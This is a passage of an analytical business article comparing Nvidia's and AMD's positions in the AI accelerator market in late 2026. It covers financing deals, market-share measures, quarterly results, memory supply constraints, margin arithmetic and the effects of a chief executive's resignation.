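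Nvidia offers far more financing than AMD. By August it had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers. It also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations at a data-centre site in Ohio, where OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts for 20 years. The guarantees take effect in stages from fiscal 2029 and shrink as OpenAI pays its rent. In return, the site will hold only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions, so AMD can't compete for that capacity, which exceeds the 3 gigawatts AMD's customers plan to install in all of 2027.

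Kress said Nvidia would support nearly 2 gigawatts for another AI developer, which she did not name. She expected some people to call this circular financing, and said Nvidia could move the machines to other customers if a developer failed. That would work if one developer failed while demand stayed strong, but in a general slump Nvidia would be looking for new customers at the same time as everyone else.

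### What share of the market does Nvidia have?

Nvidia's market share depends on how the market is defined. The Oman Observer article gives a figure of 92% but does not explain it. Company accounts provide a basis for three rough alternatives for autumn 2026.

| Measure | Nvidia's share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre revenue of Nvidia and AMD | 93% | Accelerators, networking and server processors, but no custom chips |
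| The same, without AMD's server processors | At least 96% | Mostly AI systems, but no custom chips |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | Roughly 27% | Everything they build, including land, power and ordinary servers |

The share in the first row is close to the Oman Observer's 92%, but it excludes Google's and Amazon's chips. It is therefore easy to get a share above 90% by leaving out custom chips, but that figure doesn't measure competition from them, which is the larger threat to Nvidia.

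The last row is more useful for tracking them, because a cloud company that fills its data centers with its own chips spends less of its budget at Nvidia. Nvidia sold the large cloud companies about $152 billion of equipment in the nine months to October and was on course for perhaps $220 billion over the year. Kress put the five largest companies' capital spending at nearly $800 billion in 2026. The 27% is the ratio of these two annual figures, and it is approximate because they may not cover exactly the same companies.

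Kress expected those five companies to spend $1.3 trillion in 2027, an increase of about 63%. Nvidia now expects its revenue to grow by about 75%. If both forecasts are right, Nvidia's revenue will grow faster than its largest customers' budgets, even as those customers install more of their own chips. Higher prices and sales to other customers account for some of that growth, so Nvidia could still end up with a smaller share of the five companies' computing.

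Nobody outside Nvidia can calculate its share of inference. The company does not report training and inference revenue separately (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

### The quarter to 25 October 2026

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, up 103% from a year earlier. Analysts had expected $109.1 billion, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). Data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, up 110%, and the gross margin was 74.8%.

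Nvidia earned about $20 billion from Vera Rubin in the product's first quarter, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia did not reveal how many racks it had shipped, but in August Kress had estimated that it could earn about $40 billion from each gigawatt of Vera Rubin. At that rate, $20 billion corresponds to roughly half a gigawatt. Customers plan to install an average of 0.75 gigawatts of AMD systems per quarter in 2027. Nvidia came fairly close to that pace in a quarter when it was only starting to ship Vera Rubin.

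Blackwood reported that Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin rack, was already running at Google, Microsoft, Oracle and two smaller clouds. Google has its own chips, and Microsoft and Oracle have both ordered Helios, so all three were adding Nvidia's system alongside its rivals' products.

| | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter ended | 25 October 2026 | Late September 2026 |
| Data-centre revenue | $107.6 billion | $8.5 billion |
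| Growth over a year | 110% | 97% |
| Increase over a year | $56.4 billion | About $4.2 billion |
| Forecast total revenue, next quarter | $130 billion | $17 billion |
| Forecast growth, following year | About 75% | More than 80% |

Nvidia's data-centre business was about 12 times the size of AMD's, after adjusting for the different dates of their quarters. Nvidia's quarter ended about a month later than AMD's, and at Nvidia's recent growth rate of 21% a quarter, an extra month adds 6% or 7%.

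AMD's server processors affect the comparison much more. AMD's data-centre AI revenue was less than about $4.3 billion, so Nvidia's business was at least 25 times as large as the part of AMD that competes with it most directly. AMD's data-centre AI revenue also grew by less than the 97% in the table, so AMD was losing ground to Nvidia in accelerators over that year, although it signed the largest contracts in its history.

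These figures do not yet measure how well Helios competes, because AMD began shipping the MI455X only during the quarter. Most of its accelerator revenue probably came from the MI355X and other older chips that customers buy in separate servers. The results for the first half of 2027 will allow the first fair comparison.

### The forecasts for 2027

Nvidia's revenue forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter implies growth of 12%, but that quarter has an extra week. Weekly revenue would grow only 4%, from about $8.9 billion in the October quarter to about $9.3 billion. This is weak evidence for the bearish view that a slowdown is starting, because Nvidia beat its $108 billion forecast for the October quarter by 7%.

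In August Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028, which ends in late January 2028. In *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*, Morningstar expected that figure to prove conservative, since Nvidia could sell more if its suppliers expanded faster. In November Nvidia raised the forecast to about 75%. Its revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 plus its $130 billion forecast for the fourth comes to about $424 billion, so 75% growth would bring in about $741 billion in fiscal 2028.

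Before the August call, analysts had expected Nvidia's sales to reach about $570 billion in fiscal 2028. The forecast rose by about $171 billion in the four months after the Anthropic deal, which is about four times the $42 billion that AMD's whole AI business might earn in 2027, on the estimate above.

AMD could still gain share slowly. If its AI revenue grows from about $16.5 billion in 2026 to $42 billion, and data centres still make up 93% of Nvidia's sales, as they do now, AMD's share of the two companies' combined AI revenue would rise from about 4% to 6%. That growth would be a success for AMD but would have little noticeable effect on Nvidia's revenue.

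AMD's gain looks larger in gigawatts. At $40 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia's forecast data-centre sales would amount to about 17 gigawatts. AMD's 3 gigawatts would then be about 15% of the two companies' combined total. The 6% figure is lower because AMD earns much less per gigawatt. If Helios does about as much work per watt as Vera Rubin, 15% is a better guide to the share of computing power that customers will get from AMD.

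### Memory, packaging and advance orders

Most of Nvidia's rivals need the same few factories as Nvidia does, which limits how quickly they can take business from it. An advanced accelerator passes through four main steps:

1. *Chipmaking.* TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, prints the processor's circuits on discs of silicon.
2. *Memory.* SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron stacks thin memory chips on top of one another and wires them together vertically. This is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data much faster than ordinary memory.
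3. *Packaging.* TSMC or another specialist mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a finely wired base, so that data has only a few millimetres to travel.
4. *Assembly.* Server makers build the finished parts into racks.

A shortage at any of these steps limits the number of finished machines. AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium go through the same steps, and TSMC makes the main processor for all of them. A new design therefore gives customers another option but adds no factory capacity. Anthropic's planned chip would be a partial exception if Samsung makes it, but it too would probably need scarce memory.

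Memory was the input in shortest supply in 2026, which put AMD at a disadvantage. An MI455X uses twelve stacks of high-bandwidth memory and Nvidia's Rubin uses eight, so 240 stacks would supply 30 of Nvidia's GPUs but only 20 of AMD's. The large memory makes Helios's specifications attractive, but it also makes the system harder to build in a shortage. AMD's MI450X, which has the same amount of memory as Rubin, would ease the problem.

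Rising memory prices also hurt AMD more than Nvidia. If memory costs $20 per gigabyte, which is only a guess, the memory in an MI455X costs about $8,600 and that in a Rubin GPU about $5,800. At the $4 million per rack assumed above, AMD gets about $55,000 per GPU, so a doubling of memory prices would add 16% of the selling price to its costs. Nvidia expects the Ohio site to bring it $150 billion to $200 billion for about 1.5 million GPUs, or at least $100,000 per GPU, including everything sold with it. The same doubling would add less than 6% of that to Nvidia's costs.

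Nvidia has reserved much of the supply in advance. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July, mainly for memory, and to $390 billion by October. A memory maker with a firm order for several years can safely pay for a new factory, and the buyer gets first claim to the factory's output. Of the July total, Nvidia had to spend $92 billion in the rest of fiscal 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028 and $88 billion in fiscal 2029. In November it had also added suppliers of packaging and of the boards underneath the chips, according to Eastmoney.

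AMD can't match orders of this size, though it secured more supply for 2027. But the commitments are also a large risk for Nvidia. At its forecast margin, Nvidia would spend about $204 billion on production in fiscal 2028, so the commitments cover nearly two years of spending at that rate. If demand fell sharply, Nvidia would have to keep buying parts for machines it couldn't sell at the old price, while a rival with fewer commitments could wait for memory to get cheaper.

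For now, the shortage gives AMD an opening. Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales until at least January 2028. If customers still want to double their purchases, as their August forecasts suggested, they would want about $106 billion more next year than Nvidia can deliver. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that is about 2.7 gigawatts, close to the 3 gigawatts AMD's customers plan to install. AMD could therefore sell nearly all its 2027 output to customers Nvidia can't supply, provided AMD's memory purchases don't reduce the memory available to Nvidia.

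### Why is Nvidia's margin falling?

Nvidia expects its gross margin to drop from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, then recover to 72% or 73% in fiscal 2028. Kress blamed the drop on memory costs and said price increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which begins in February 2027. The increases suggest that rivals are not forcing Nvidia to cut prices.

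The arithmetic supports Kress's explanation, because a company that raises its prices only enough to cover extra costs reports a lower margin even though it earns the same amount per product. For example, a product that sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, including $10 of memory, has a 75% margin. If the price of memory doubles, the cost rises to $35. Nvidia can raise the price to $110 and still earn $75 on each sale, but its margin falls to 68%. To keep the margin at 75%, it would have to charge $140.

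Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reported that sellers had told customers to expect AI servers to cost over 15% more in some cases because of memory. By this measure, competition from AMD had not yet lowered Nvidia's prices, which is what buyers want most from a second supplier. But Nvidia might have raised prices further if customers had had no alternative, though nobody can observe what it would have charged.

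Nvidia's gross profit was also still growing quickly. If it earns a gross margin of 72.5% on revenue of $741 billion in fiscal 2028, its gross profit will be about $537 billion, roughly 70% more than the year before.

### The change of chief executive

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 over his personal conduct, and Kress became interim chief executive. Nvidia's shares fell about 14% in early trading that day, while AMD's rose 2% and Broadcom's 1.4% (Ruchica S, 2026, *Nvidia Fell 14% After Jensen Huang Quit. Why Did AMD Rise?*). The gains suggested that investors saw an opening for AMD's accelerators and for the custom chips Broadcom helps customers build.

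Trabelsi reported in Globes that morning that analysts thought the uncertainty might push cloud companies to diversify faster. In ABC News' *Fallout from the Nvidia scandal may dampen the exuberance* (2026), the finance professor Chester Spatt said buyers could become "much more reluctant to concentrate their purchases with a single source." Bret Greenstein of the consultancy West Monroe thought the market, which had effectively been a monopoly, could become "a horse race again."

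Others thought Nvidia's lead would survive. *Nvidia loses its 'Godfather of AI' and now faces first big test* (Revell, 2026) reported that analysts still considered Nvidia the "clear leader" in AI chips. In the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, Jay Aldebert of International Services said that whenever a competitor had matched Nvidia's chips, Nvidia had released a better one.

The share prices fit this calmer view. If investors had expected customers to permanently move even one gigawatt a year from Nvidia to AMD, they would have added about $16 billion, or 17%, to AMD's expected 2027 revenue of $94 billion. But AMD's shares rose 2%, or about 3% relative to a falling market. Investors evidently thought Nvidia had become riskier but did not expect its customers to leave in large numbers. Spatt also said the rivals' gains would be smaller than Nvidia's losses.

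Nvidia's shares fell more than 36% in the month before its results on 17 November (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). The drop on 12 November was less than half of that. The shares rose more than 4% in late trading after the results, which included the higher forecast for fiscal 2028.

Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, concluded that Nvidia had shown it could operate without its founder but had not shown who would set its direction. He pointed out that the quarter had closed before Huang left, so the raised forecast was better evidence than the results. Even the forecast is limited evidence, because it rests on orders, products and supply agreements from Huang's time in charge. Large customers plan their purchases one to two years ahead, so any that lost confidence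 in November 2026 might not reduce their orders until 2028.

Huang's departure could change how Nvidia treats customers who also buy from rivals. He had watched closely how Nvidia divided its scarce chips, and buyers had reason to worry about offending the company. In November, management said that Nvidia charged customers uniform prices and gave priority to those whose sites and funding were ready. If customers believe that, they will be less afraid to order from AMD. But the statement is weak evidence, because Nvidia would be unlikely to announce a policy of punishing them even if it had one.

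The scandal also made stricter US export controls more likely. In its August forecast, Nvidia already assumed no revenue from selling data-centre computing products to China. Tighter rules could still reduce its sales to data centres outside China that serve Chinese companies, but AMD would probably face the same rules.

Nvidia had not chosen a permanent chief executive when it reported its results, but its relations with Anthropic continued as before. On 20 November, eight days after Huang resigned, Anthropic closed the private share sale in which both Nvidia and AMD invested.

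### Why Nvidia could lose ground

Nvidia's prices leave rivals plenty of room to undercut it. Huang put the cost of a gigawatt data centre at about $60 billion, including the $40 billion that Nvidia could earn. That leaves $20 billion for the building, power equipment and everything else. If AMD's hardware costs $16 billion per gigawatt, the same site would cost $36 billion with AMD's Helios racks. Those racks would then need to do only 60% as much work as Nvidia's to match their cost per unit of work, and on paper the two perform about equally.

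This comparison probably exaggerates AMD's advantage. Nvidia's $40 billion includes several kinds of networking and optional processors for very fast replies, while AMD's $16 billion is an estimate that may cover less equipment. If the comparable figure for Nvidia were $30 billion, Helios would have to do 72% as much work as Nvidia's system, which would still leave AMD a large margin for error.

Nvidia's biggest customers are also the ones with the most alternatives. The largest cloud companies accounted for about $60 billion, or 56%, of its data-centre revenue in the October quarter. They can order Helios, and several have their own chips. Even if they stay with Nvidia, they could hurt it by negotiating lower prices. At Nvidia's gross margin of 72.5%, a 20% discount on hardware that now sells for $100 would cut its gross profit from $72.50 to $52.50, a fall of 28%, even if it shipped just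 as many machines. On the November call, management expressed confidence in its prices but did not rule out adjusting them in response to competition.

Nvidia is also relying more on AI developers that are working hard to diversify their chip suppliers. It expected the main ones to provide about 15% of its data-centre revenue in fiscal 2027, and those it supports financially to provide about a quarter of its business the year after. OpenAI has agreements with AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, and Anthropic has even larger commitments to Google's and Amazon's chips. Even Huang claimed only that the developers would use Nvidia "for a lot of their computing".

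Inference is the easiest work for these customers to move off Nvidia. They can move it one model at a time, and AMD's chips have come closest to Nvidia's in inference tests. Kress said token prices had fallen almost 60% since May, while rents for Nvidia's GPUs had risen. A company that rents GPUs to sell tokens therefore pays more for each GPU and earns less per token. It can compensate by getting more tokens out of each GPU, but it also has a strong reason to try cheaper chips.

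### Why it could keep its lead

A cheaper chip can leave a customer worse off when electricity is a tighter limit than money. Suppose a customer has exactly one gigawatt of power and could earn $40 billion a year from it with Nvidia's systems. If Helios did 75% as much work with the same power, the customer would save $24 billion on the site but lose $10 billion of revenue every year. Over five years, it would be $26 billion worse off, before interest and running costs.

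In the same example, Nvidia's advantage would nearly disappear if the price of tokens halved. The customer would earn $20 billion a year with Nvidia's systems and $15 billion with AMD's, so choosing AMD would mean losing $25 billion in revenue over five years, almost exactly what the cheaper hardware saved. Nvidia's high prices are therefore easiest to justify while customers can sell everything they produce at a good price. If Helios does as much work per watt as Vera Rubin, AMD's racks are the better purchase at any token price, so independent measurements of Helios will be very important.

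AMD will also be competing with newer Nvidia systems by the time it ships in volume. Nvidia plans to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and the Feynman generation in 2028. According to Kerravala, large cloud companies needed about a month to get Vera Rubin running, half as long as its predecessor took. Such quick deployment gives customers less reason to switch to AMD, which is still learning to build its first rack in large numbers.

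Kerravala thinks Nvidia's real protection is the systems, software and supply chain around its chips. The supply chain may be the strongest of the three for the next year or two. Software gets easier to replace as AI agents improve, and AMD now sells a complete rack, but no rival can quickly get the memory Nvidia has already reserved. So until at least January 2028, Nvidia's sales depend mostly on how much it can make.

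Once customers can choose between suppliers without waiting in a queue, the case that Nvidia's position is eroding will be much stronger. Nvidia's margin could be an early sign. If it doesn't recover when memory becomes cheaper, customers have probably started to negotiate lower prices.
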